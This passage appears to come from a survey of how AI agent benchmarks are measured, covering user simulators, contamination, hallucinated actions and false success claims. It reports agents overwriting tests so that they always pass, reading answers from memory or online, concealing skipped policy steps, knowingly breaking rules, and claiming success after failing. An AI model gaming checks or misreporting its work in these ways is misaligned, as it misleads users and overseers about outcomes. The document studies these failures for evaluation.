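Three of the four results are close together, and most of the nine-point range comes from Sonnet 4.5. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), a later experiment with newer models, found a wider spread. It paired one GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulated customers on 375 tasks, and the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the customer. On retail tasks alone, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. The experiment ran each task only once per customer, but with 114 retail tasks, chance adds an error of about four points to each score, far too little to explain a 30-point range.

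They also checked whether the simulated customers followed their own instructions. In 24.4% of the episodes that the agent passed, the customer had broken at least one. The most common violation was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. For example, one customer opened the conversation by giving a name and phone number. This barely changed the pass rate, but in successful episodes the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it passed a somewhat easier task. More serious violations, such as ending the conversation early or accepting an outcome that the instructions ruled out, were rarer, but they lowered the pass rate by about 52 percentage points on average. (A language model wrote the criteria for these violations and the same model applied them, with only a small human audit.)

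A completion score can mislead when a simulator plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative: they tended to give all their information at once, and when the agent made an error, they quietly changed course where a person would have objected. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this creates an "easy mode" that raises success rates above those with human customers.

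Seshadri and colleagues found an error that was less uniform across tasks. With human customers in the United States, their agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 67.8% in the table, because the people did only 18 tasks, which the researchers had picked to cover six levels of difficulty evenly. That selection makes the average with simulated customers 50% on those tasks, so the overall gap is about five points. The gaps at particular levels are larger. The agent succeeded with 39.0% of the people on tasks it had passed in three of five simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks it had never passed in simulation. Part of the second gap comes from selection, because tasks chosen for five straight failures will tend to look easier on any retest.

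The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A test with one simulated customer cannot reveal differences between groups of users.

If two research groups use different simulators, a nine-point gap between their systems may come entirely from the simulators. Using one simulator for both systems removes that problem, but the choice of simulator can still favour one design. For example, a simulated customer who volunteers all the relevant information removes the advantage of an agent that asks good questions. In one of Yang and Shi's comparisons, a team of agents and a single agent tied under one simulator, but the team led by 10 points under another. An evaluator claiming a gain of that size should check that it holds with at least two simulators, and preferably with some real people.

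### Shortcuts and memorised answers

An agent can sometimes pass by reading the answer or tampering with the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could reach. Zhu and colleagues showed that the password didn't prevent agents from listing or overwriting the files. An agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In KernelBench, the correct output stayed in the graphics processor's memory, where the program under test could read it.

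These demonstrations show what an agent could do, but they don't show that the published scores came from cheating. Researchers who read agents' logs have, however, found some agents searching Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, for the benchmark itself instead of solving the task. Grading only the final answer doesn't reveal whether the agent worked it out or looked it up, so somebody has to read the logs, or have a model read them and check what it flags.

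A shortcut helps only the systems that find it, so it can easily change which system scores higher. Teams may have an unfair advantage because several agents exploring the same environment have more chances to come across an exposed answer, and a team with a web-search agent can find answers online that a single agent without the tool cannot. Giving both systems the same tools removes part of that advantage, and blocking access to the answers removes the rest.

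Contamination is harder to detect because it happens before the test. If the tasks and their solutions were in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers, and its log will look like an ordinary success. Only three of the ten audited benchmarks had safeguards against this, such as keeping some tasks private. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their agent partly because it came out in May 2024, a month before τ-bench. They could not rule out contamination in the newer models that simulated the customer, so the higher score with Sonnet 4.5 may reflect a better simulator or one that had seen the tasks.

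Contamination can reverse the ranking of two different models. It is less of a problem when a single agent and a team use the same model, since both can draw on the same memorised answers. It then mostly makes real differences look smaller. If both systems pass 30% of the tasks from memory and differ by 10 points on the rest, the measured gap is 7 points.

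## What counts as a hallucinated action, and how is its rate measured?

An agent that wrongly cancels an airline customer's flight may have invented an insurance policy, misread the fare rules, or known that the cancellation wasn't allowed and made it anyway because the customer insisted. When researchers report that a team of agents hallucinates less, they usually mean that it acts on invented or misread information less often. To test that claim, an evaluator needs a definition that separates these causes and a counting method that doesn't favour one system design.

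### A definition based on what the agent had in front of it

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination specifically for agents. An action is hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the agent's earlier actions and their results, or its latest observation. These are the three things an agent can draw on when it chooses its next action.

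- An agent is unfaithful to its instructions if it pursues a different goal, oversteps a constraint or uses functions that nobody gave it.
- It is unfaithful to its history if it redoes a step it has completed or ignores a result it has received.
- It is unfaithful to its observations if, for example, it clicks a button that isn't on the page.

Whether an action counts as hallucinated depends on the agent's context, not on the truth. For example, if a corrupted record lists insurance that the passenger never bought, an agent that reads the record and cancels has acted faithfully.

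Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, which include any incorrect or suboptimal action. An agent can also go wrong because it doesn't know the software, plans badly, or has lost part of its history to a limited context window. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated office has to message two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tries to open Mark's conversation with a malformed click, because it doesn't know how the chat interface works. This action is wrong but not hallucinated. The screen still shows the conversation with Mike, but the agent acts as if it had switched and sends Mark's password to Mike. This second action is a hallucination because it contradicts what is on the screen.

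The two errors need different remedies. Documentation for the chat program would probably have prevented the bad click, but it wouldn't have prevented the leak, since the agent already had the information it needed.

Whether hallucinated actions are always wrong depends on what "wrong" means. Suppose an agent assumes, without opening the booking, that a sick passenger has insurance. It cancels the booking, and she turns out to be insured. The result is correct, so the action is wrong only if acting without grounds is itself an error. It seems better to count it as one, because an agent that acts this way will sooner or later cancel the booking of someone without insurance. Evaluators who look for hallucinations only in failed episodes will therefore miss some.

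### Cases near the boundary

A call to a tool that doesn't exist, such as an invented `waive_fare_rules`, is the easiest case to detect, because a program can check the name against the tools listed in the instructions. The call itself does no damage, because the harness returns an error, but the agent may then continue as though the call had worked.

An invented argument also counts as a hallucinated action, as when an agent cancels a booking number that appears nowhere in its context. The case is less clear when the context never contained the information the agent needed. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents whose prompt listed each tool's name and description but not its parameters. The agents guessed the parameter names, writing `duration` where a calendar tool required `duration_minutes`. A count of invalid arguments would record these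 guesses as fabrications, but the prompt never gave the agents the correct names, so it makes more sense to blame the harness.

The same harness also produced behavior that looks much more like hallucination. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in one output, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call. Agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0 to 42.5% of episodes, depending on the model. The models did make up those results, but Gurram attributes much of the problem to this design. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, and the finding is more useful as a warning about comparing systems than as a record of these models' abilities. Two systems that run on the same model can have different hallucination rates because only one harness stops the output after a tool call.

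Whether a repeated step counts as a hallucinated action depends on the circumstances. Looking up the same booking twice for no reason conflicts with the history, but retrying after a timeout doesn't. Repeating a lookup is also understandable if the harness has trimmed the first one from the agent's context. Identical sequences of actions can therefore need different labels, and an evaluator can only tell them apart if the log preserves the exact input to each model call.

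If an agent clicks the wrong button because it doesn't understand the interface, the click is an error but not a hallucination, as long as the button exists. Zhang and colleagues describe a borderline case in which an agent tries to click element `339` when the button's identifier is `a339`, possibly because most identifiers on the page are plain numbers. Element `339` doesn't exist, but the agent may have miscopied the identifier rather than formed a false belief about the page. The researchers left such cases out of their benchmark because the cause is ambiguous.

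The hardest case is an agent that knows the passenger has no insurance, knows the rule and cancels anyway. The action oversteps a constraint, which makes it a hallucination of the first type. But Zhang and colleagues also write that a hallucinated action results from fabricated or misperceived information, and this agent had the facts right. Their definition therefore leaves evaluators to decide whether deliberate rule-breaking counts, and readers can't interpret a paper's rate unless the paper states that decision.

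### False beliefs

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose a definition that covers summaries and answers to questions as well as actions. The evaluator first specifies a reference world $W$, such as a database or a web page, along with the part of it that the model can see and a policy $P$ for deciding which source prevails when sources conflict. The model's output $y$, produced in response to an input $x$, expresses or implies a set of claims $C(y)$. A truth function $T$ labels each claim true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if

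$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \;\text{ such that }\; T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}.$$

In one example, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that tries to click "Submit" implies that the button exists, but the page shows that it doesn't.

Liu and colleagues' definition covers more kinds of output than Zhang and colleagues' does, but fewer kinds of mistaken action, because it counts only incorrect beliefs as hallucinations. An agent with correct beliefs that chooses a bad action has made a planning error, and one that ignores its goal has made an instruction-following error. The agent that knowingly breaks the cancellation rule therefore isn't hallucinating under this definition.

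The definitions also differ on whether an unsupported guess is a hallucination. In one of Zhang and colleagues' episodes, an agent asks a chief technology officer to approve taking some code repositories offline, and she asks how long they will be unavailable. The agent answers "1-2 weeks", though its context contains no estimate. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a clear hallucination, but it is less clearly one under the formula above because the claim is unsupported and not known to be false. Liu and colleagues warn against automatically treating unknown claims as hallucinations. An evaluator of agents should probably add a rule that an unsupported guess stated as fact counts, since the officer may approve the request because of it.

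The definitions also differ on outdated information. *Global Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a figure in a telecom company's records changed after an agent based on gpt-6-sol had read it. When the system checked only ordinary policy conditions, the agent acted on the old figure in 10 out of 10 episodes and never looked it up again unprompted. Every action was faithful to what the agent had read, so its belief counts as false only if the reference world is the current database rather than the agent's view of it. τ²-bench's grader didn't penalise the agent for acting on the old figure.

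### Wrongful writes

Both definitions require a judgement about what the agent believed or had grounds to believe. An evaluator can avoid that judgement by counting wrongful writes, which are changes to the environment that the reference solution does not contain, such as cancelling a flight that should have been kept. This requires only the log of executed calls, the reference solution and a list of the tools that can change something. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes how τ²-bench separates read-only tools from those that change data, which makes the benchmark well suited to this count.

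Yang and Shi use a narrower version, counting a wrongful write only on tasks whose reference solution contains no write. This covers 16 telecom tasks, 3 retail tasks and 24 of their 50 airline tasks. If a task requires a flight change and the agent moves the passenger to the wrong flight, the agent fails the task, but the error isn't included in this count.

The table compares the three approaches on some invented airline cases, using the broader version of a wrongful write.

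| What the agent does | Unfaithful to its context? | False belief? | Wrongful write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a tool that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancels because it invented an insurance policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels although it knows the rule forbids it | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Looks up the same booking twice for no reason | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Cancels on a record that has since changed | No | Depends on the reference world | Yes, if the reference reflects the change |
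| Tells the customer an invented refund date | Yes | Only if the date is false or guesses count | No |

A count of wrongful writes, like a comparison of databases, penalises acceptable solutions that the task's author didn't foresee and misses harmful lookups and messages. It also depends on the reference being correct. When Gurram audited 945 tasks in a synthetic tool-use benchmark, the reference sequence of calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of them. Such errors are still easier to find and fix than a judge's mistake about what an agent believed, because anyone can compare the reference with the request.

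Wrongful writes are a better headline measure than hallucination labels for comparing a single agent with a team. They capture most of what an airline would care about, and evaluators can count them without first deciding which borderline cases are hallucinations. Hallucination labels are more useful afterwards, for explaining why the wrongful writes happened.

Teams raise one further problem for any definition based on context. Suppose a worker reads a booking without insurance and tells the orchestrator that the passenger is insured. The orchestrator believes it and cancels. Judged against its own context, the orchestrator acted faithfully, and the only hallucination is a line in an internal message. A single agent that made the same mistake would have committed a hallucinated cancellation. An evaluator who examines only the calls that reach the database would conclude that the team doesn't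 hallucinate, although the passenger's booking is gone in both cases. Judging each action against everything that any agent in the system has observed removes this advantage. (Working out which agent introduced the error is a separate task.)

### Freezing an episode at a risky step

Hallucinations are hard to study in full episodes because they appear at different points in each run, or not at all. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by saving the agent's complete input just before a step where hallucination is likely. They then give every model this same input and have it generate only the next action.

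The researchers found the risky steps by running agents in six existing environments, including τ-bench and WebArena, and looking for situations that repeatedly led to unfaithful actions. They identified six types: a colleague asks something the agent can't know, an earlier action didn't have its expected effect, the goal is impossible, the instructions are defective, the history contains repetition or errors, or an irrelevant pop-up appears. They kept a step only if the context contained enough evidence for a correct decision, which excludes cases where the agent simply lacked the information to decide. They then used a language model, o4-mini, to create more test cases by rewriting parts of the saved observations.

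A judge, also o4-mini, reads each model's reasoning and proposed action, with a separate prompt for each type of risk. It gives 2 points for a faithful action, 0 for a hallucinated one and 1 for an incomplete one, such as continuing to search for a field that isn't there without saying that the task is impossible. Let $C$ be the set of saved steps and $s_c$ the points for step $c$. The published utility scores run from 0 to 1, which fits the points divided by two:

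$$\mathrm{US} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{s_c}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{HR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mathbb{1}[s_c = 0].$$

US is the utility score and HR the hallucination rate. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Across models from 2024 and 2025, hallucination rates ranged from about 26% for DeepSeek-reasoner, on an incomplete set of cases, to 44% for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o's rate was 34%. These figures are out of date, but the variation between situations is still informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 63% of cases with an impossible goal and 8% of cases with a pop-up, so the overall rate depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of cases.

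The hallucination rate is also a poor measure of how often a model does the right thing. Combining the two formulas gives the share of faithful actions, $2\,\mathrm{US} + \mathrm{HR} - 1$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hallucinated less than Qwen2.5-32B (29.0% against 32.4%), but it also took the faithful action slightly less often (46.0% against 48.6%), because more of its actions were incomplete. A team whose agents keep passing a problem back and forth could lower its hallucination rate in the same way.

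Zhang and colleagues checked their judge by comparing three judge models with human labels on 160 cases. The models agreed with the human labels on 76 to 77% of all cases and on 79 to 90% of the hallucinated ones. The judge they used for the benchmark had the lowest agreement on both measures. When they reran it with some randomness in its output, its verdicts matched its earlier ones 82 to 85% of the time.

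The measured rate also depends on how often the judge wrongly flags faithful actions, which can matter more than its accuracy on hallucinated ones. Suppose 30% of actions are hallucinated and the judge catches 79% of them. The measured rate is 27% if the judge also flags 5% of the faithful actions, but 34% if it flags 15%. A difference of a few points between two systems could therefore come entirely from the judge's errors, especially if one system's reasoning is harder for it to follow.

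Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Gurram built a program that checks each run against recomputed tool results, and three annotators labelled a sample of the same runs. The program and the annotators' majority disagreed on 18 of them. The tool results supported the program in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. The annotators had seen only a description of each task, without the correct values, so they often accepted plausible inventions. People who check a judge need the same evidence that the agent had.

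A frozen-step test covers one proposed action from one model, so it can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake a step later or whether a second agent would have stopped it. This limitation is a particular problem for multi-agent systems, because those corrections are the main reason to expect a team to do better. Evaluators can use frozen steps to compare the models inside two systems, but they need to run the systems to compare them as a whole.

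### Making the request impossible

Another way to provoke hallucinations is to remove something the agent needs. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) does this with an in-car assistant that has 58 tools and 19 policies to follow. It removes a tool, a tool parameter or part of a tool's result from solvable tasks to make 90 impossible ones. For example, the driver asks for a route to Paris, but the route search returns "unknown". To pass, the agent has to acknowledge that it can't do what the driver wants, without breaking a policy or making an invalid call. A language model with information about what is missing plays the driver and labels the agent's response as an acknowledgement or a hallucination.

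The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard's irrelevance tests are a simpler version of the idea. They offer the model functions that don't fit the request, and the correct response is to call none of them. The leaderboard's third version also withholds functions in longer conversations. But Kirmayr and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove parameters or results, and that models continue prerecorded histories rather than conversations they shaped themselves.

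*TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent CAR-bench results. The table shows how often each model passed an impossible task on all three attempts. The figure for GLM-5.2 was calculated from its published average and its scores on the other two task types.

| Model | Passed all three attempts | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | Kirmayr and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | Kirmayr and colleagues |
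| GPT-5.2 | 57% | Kirmayr and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 60% | Kirmayr and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | about 64% | Wu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | Wu and colleagues |

The trend is upward, but the two groups may have used different settings, and all of these models are older than the GPT-6 models in ShellBench's results. Better instructions can also raise scores. Wu and colleagues gave the agent written guidance selected for each turn of the conversation. On 30 unseen tasks of all types, this raised the share that GPT-5.6 Sol passed on every attempt from 50% to 70%, with no change to the model.

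Subtracting these scores from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate, because an agent can also fail by breaking an unrelated policy or because the simulated driver makes a mistake. Kirmayr and colleagues ran GPT-5 five times on each impossible task and found 22 errors by the simulated driver. On eight of the 90 tasks, those errors were the only reason GPT-5 didn't pass every time.

The failures also include behaviour that not everyone would call hallucination. In one task, a driver asks the assistant to close the windows and turn on the front defrost. Policy requires raising the fan speed first, but the fan tool is missing. Without the guidance, GPT-5.5 skipped that step, turned on the defrost and air conditioning, and told the driver that both were on. Wu and colleagues call this fabricated compliance. The model used real tools and its statement was true, but it broke a policy and didn't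 mention the skipped step. Liu and colleagues' definition wouldn't count this as a hallucination.

Silent omissions like the missing fan step made up about 70% of the GPT-5 failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed by hand. GPT-4.1 actively invented a capability or a success in about 40% of its analysed failures. Stronger models may therefore have improved more than their CAR-bench scores suggest if hallucination requires a false claim, but if it also includes concealment, they have partly replaced one form of hallucination with another.

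In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) create mismatches between a simulated household robot's instructions and the objects around it. They add a nonexistent object to the instructions, remove a necessary object from the scene, rename objects with synonyms, or replace the whole scene with an unrelated one. A program then checks whether the robot's goals mention objects that aren't there. This needs no judge, but it is strict about wording, so a robot that writes "bucket" when the scene lists a "pail" counts as hallucinating. It also misses mistakes involving objects that are there. One model, told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, planned to turn on the shower. Chakraborty and colleagues use cases like this to show that a plan without hallucinations can still be wrong, and even unsafe.

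*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps most requests possible but leaves out a condition that the agent has to discover. An agent told to clear a workbench may find a 50 kg cable spool that it needs a partner to lift. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 95% of tasks with direct commands, 91% of those where it had to realise that an object required two agents, and 56% of those that required comparing properties, such as finding the heaviest cup. These completion rates don't measure how often the agent hallucinated, because an agent that picks the wrong cup may have misread a weight or compared the weights badly, and only the misreading would be a hallucination. One model controls all the agents in these tasks, so the results also don't compare a single-agent system with a team.

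Wang and colleagues found that extra information can make an agent worse at noticing a constraint. When they gave Qwen2.5-72B a complete description of the environment, its success rose from 56% to 84% on tasks that required finding a tool, but fell from 65% to 43% on tasks where it had to realise that it needed a partner. They suggest that irrelevant details obscured the relevant one. If so, dividing a large context among several agents could sometimes help, although we can't tell from an older model's results whether it does.

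### Why a test rate isn't an everyday rate

All of these benchmarks select or create situations that make hallucination more likely. In HEAL, Chakraborty and colleagues also tested ordinary instructions, so their results show how large the effect can be. In one of their two simulated environments, the share of mentioned objects that didn't exist changed as follows:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Scene replaced with an unrelated one |
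|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 14.4% |

When instructions were contradictory rather than ordinary, GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 37 times as high and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about seven times as high, so no constant factor converts one kind of rate into the other. GPT-4o hallucinated less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary instructions but more often with contradictory ones.

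An everyday rate depends on how often each kind of situation arises. If situation $j$ makes up a share $q_j$ of an agent's steps and leads to hallucination at a rate $h_j$, the overall rate per step is

$$r = \sum_j q_j h_j.$$

Benchmarks like CAR-bench provide evidence about $h_j$ in difficult situations, but not about $q_j$, which depends on the users and on the system itself. Suppose an agent lacks a tool it needs on 1% of its steps, and hallucinates on 40% of those steps and 0.5% of all others. Its overall rate is about 0.9%. Suppose a company then splits the agent into specialists with fewer tools each, so that an agent lacks the tool it needs on 3% of steps. If every model behaves as before in each situation, a test of impossible requests would show no difference, but the overall rate would nearly double, to about 1.7%.

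Tests designed to elicit hallucinated actions are still worth running because they show where a system is fragile and can reveal serious errors that may be too rare to appear in a few hundred ordinary episodes. But their results apply only to the conditions tested. If an agent invented a result in 20% of episodes when a tool was missing, that doesn't mean it hallucinates 20% of the time in general.

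### Per action or per episode?

Even when evaluators agree on a definition and use ordinary tasks, the choice of denominator can determine which system looks better. Suppose a single agent takes 10 actions per episode, including an average of 0.30 hallucinated actions, while a team takes 28, including an average of 0.56. The team has more hallucinated actions per episode but a lower rate per action (2% versus 3%).

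| Measure | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per episode | 10 | 28 |
| Hallucinated share of actions | 3% | 2% |
| Hallucinated actions per episode | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Episodes with at least one, if errors are independent | 26% | 43% |

A paper could truthfully report that the team cut the hallucination rate per action by a third, even though a customer who brings one request to the airline would encounter almost twice as many hallucinated actions with the team as with the single agent. To match the single agent per episode, the team would need a rate per action below 1.1%.

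Rates per action are also easy to lower without reducing the number of mistakes. If the single agent made 20 more harmless lookups in each episode, its rate would fall from 3% to 1%. Multi-agent systems routinely take extra actions, so this measure will tend to favour them. It can help a developer judge how reliable a model is at each step, but it shouldn't be the basis for choosing between designs.

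The last row of the table assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. One false belief can produce several bad actions in a row. If the team's errors always came in groups of four, only 14% of its episodes would contain any. If the single agent never made more than one error per episode, 30% of its episodes would be affected, so the team would again look better. Seeing this requires both the average number of errors per episode and the share of episodes affected.

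The kind of action also matters. Suppose 12 of the team's 28 actions are internal messages, which contain 0.30 of its 0.56 hallucinations per episode. If a checking agent corrects all of these hallucinations, 0.26 per episode remain, fewer than the single agent's 0.30. The team is then arguably safer, although its total is higher.

Wrongful-write rates also use two other denominators. The first is the number of failed episodes. If a team makes 10 wrongful writes among 50 failures, and an engineer then fixes 25 failures of other kinds, the wrongful share rises from 20% to 40% even though the team makes no more wrongful writes than before. The second is the number of tasks where a wrongful write could occur. Under Yang and Shi's definition, six wrongful writes in one run of the 50 airline tasks would be 12% of all episodes but 25% of the 24 where one was possible. Retail has only three eligible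 tasks, so a single wrongful write in one run would produce a rate of 33%, and the raw count is less misleading than any percentage.

In HEAL, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate in unrelated scenes was 14% as a share of all the objects it mentioned, but 40% as a share of the missing objects it could have mentioned. Chakraborty and colleagues report both because the first measure gives longer outputs a lower rate, since they contain more real objects.

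### What to report

An evaluation that claims a team takes fewer mistaken actions should report wrongful writes per episode on ordinary tasks as its main result, along with the number of eligible tasks. It should also report the share of episodes with at least one wrongful write, because a few disastrous episodes and many minor ones call for different responses. Readers also need the average number of actions to convert between rates.

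If the paper also claims fewer hallucinations, it should state whether guesses, silent omissions and deliberate rule-breaking count as hallucinations. It should report hallucinated actions per episode separately for changes to the environment, lookups, messages to users and messages between agents. The judge should see everything the system had observed, and people with the same evidence should check a sample of its verdicts for each design, including actions it considered faithful. Results from frozen steps and impossible requests should go in a separate table, broken down by the situation that produced them. If the evaluator can estimate how often each situation arises for each design in normal use, those estimates would do more to relate the test results to everyday performance than a more precise rate would.

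## How often do agents report success when the task failed?

An agent reports a false success when it claims to have completed a task but the environment shows that it hasn't, such as when it writes "your refund is on its way" without issuing a refund. Published rates of false success range from a few percent to almost 90%. Some of that variation comes from differences between agents, but a good part comes from researchers using different denominators to calculate the rate.

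### One table, two rates

Suppose an airline's agent handles 100 requests and completes 90 of them. It reports success on all 90 and on eight of the ten it failed.

| | Task done | Task not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| Agent doesn't claim success | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The agent claimed success in 8 of its 10 failures (80%), but only 8 of its 98 claims of success were false (about 8%). A paper could call either figure the rate of false success. The 80% shows how rarely the agent reports its failures. The 8% matters more to a customer who has just read that her refund went through, because it is the chance that the message is false.

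Let $p$ be the share of episodes the agent completes, $c$ the share of completed episodes in which it claims success, and $f$ the share of failed episodes in which it does so. The share of its claims that are false is then

$$q = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pc}.$$

A weaker agent might complete 30 of 100 requests and claim success on all 30, as well as on 28 of the 70 it failed. Its $f$ is 40%, half that of the airline's agent, but 48% of its success claims (28 of 58) are false.

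*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting both how often agents claim completion when they have failed and how often their completion claims are false. Two coding agents control simulated robot arms on 30 tasks, such as building a house from a picture. An episode ends when the agent declares the task complete, gives up or runs out of time, and a hidden scorer decides whether it succeeded. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, but only 26.0% of its completion claims were false. For Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 70.9% and 21.8%.

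The same experiments show how $f$ can mislead when a system improves. In one comparison, Claude Code either issued a single robot action at a time or wrote short programs that combined actions and checked the results, with 90 episodes of each. With programs, its failures fell from 38 to 22 and its false claims from 27 to 19, but $f$ rose from 71.1% to 86.4%, which on its own would suggest the agent had become less honest. In another comparison, which added automatic checks and retries for failed grasps and placements, $f$ fell from 87.5% to 75.0%, but false claims in 60 episodes rose from 14 to 15 because the agent failed more often.

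These samples are small. Like a count of wrongful writes per failed episode, $f$ can also mislead because it rises when a system fixes its other failures. The number of false successes per 100 episodes avoids this problem and should be reported next to the two rates.

### The same model can have very different rates

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is another test of simulated robots, with 25 tasks and three attempts at each. It told agents to finish with a call that includes a true-or-false field for whether the task succeeded. The last column below comes from its counts.

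| System | Failures claimed as successes | Success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code (Bai and colleagues) | 82.1% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex (Bai and colleagues) | 70.9% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code (Lyu and colleagues) | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a plain harness (Lyu and colleagues) | 34.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex (Lyu and colleagues) | 15.0% | 5.3% |

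GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex in both studies, but it claimed success in 71% of its failures in one and 15% in the other. Although the lower figure is imprecise because it represents 3 of only 20 failures, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The studies used different tasks and different ways of ending an episode. An explicit field for success or failure may make it easier for an agent to report failure, though neither study tested this.

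A study will also report a higher rate of false success claims if it leaves out failed episodes that end without any claim. Opus 5 in Claude Code ran out of budget before giving a verdict in 18 of its 41 failures. It claimed success in 11 of the other 23, which is 27% of all its failures but 48% of those in which it gave a verdict.

The agents often had the evidence they needed to tell that they had failed. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh model only the final camera images that the agent had already received, and it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's as failures. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

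### Customer service and everyday apps

False success is also common in customer service. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) took 9,876 τ²-bench episodes by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard and sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. Phrases like "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases like "I'm unable to" as an admission of failure. By this rule, 36% of the failures were false successes, 44% were admissions and the rest were unclear. The false-success share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

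Those figures are all values of $f$. If every completed episode also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims in this collection were false. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because in some completed episodes the agent correctly refused the task and had no success to claim.

People who read 200 of the messages agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the time. But the rule doesn't check whether the agent took the action it reported. If an agent wrongly cancels a flight and writes "your reservation has been cancelled", it would count as a false success because it failed the task and used a phrase the rule looks for, even though it told the customer accurately what happened. An agent that claims a cancellation it never made gets the same label. It would be useful to count the two cases separately, because the first customer can at least act on accurate information.

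False success made up 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures, but only 3% of telecom failures. This may be because the simulated telecom customer can look at the phone and tell the agent that it still doesn't work. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since the data included just one domain with this kind of feedback, and it had 15 false successes.

Reasoning at length didn't prevent the problem. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of the eight, and in the episodes Advani inspected, it reasoned about why the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had.

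Advani's figure for AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, is much higher, at 75.8%. Agents there write "success" or "fail" in a status field when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. The rates for individual models ranged from 67% to 89%. The 75.8% is a fair description of how these agents filled in the field, but it isn't an estimate of how often current agents mislead their users, because the models (such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3) date from 2024 or earlier and the percentage covers only failures in which the agent wrote a status. Advani set aside 3,120 runs that ended without one. He also excluded two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, since their status carries no information.

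### Why judges miss it

A company can't compare every real conversation with a reference database, so a common alternative is to have a language model read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts on τ²-bench episodes. The score was how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The best combination of model and prompt scored 64%. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

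The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. They rated episodes as more complete when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result. Its score rose from 58% to 64% when Advani deleted the closing message.

A much simpler program did better, scoring about 83% on the same measure for tasks absent from its training data. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and learns from labelled episodes which of them are associated with false success. However, it depends heavily on the vocabulary of the domain it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored between 66% and 70%.

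Advani also reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of episodes, the simple program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The accompanying precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test episodes but only about 7% of the program's. At a rate of 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of episodes would have caught only about 22% of the false successes.

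The AppWorld results are even less informative about judges. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from admitted failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a judge that always answered correctly would have scored no better than chance.

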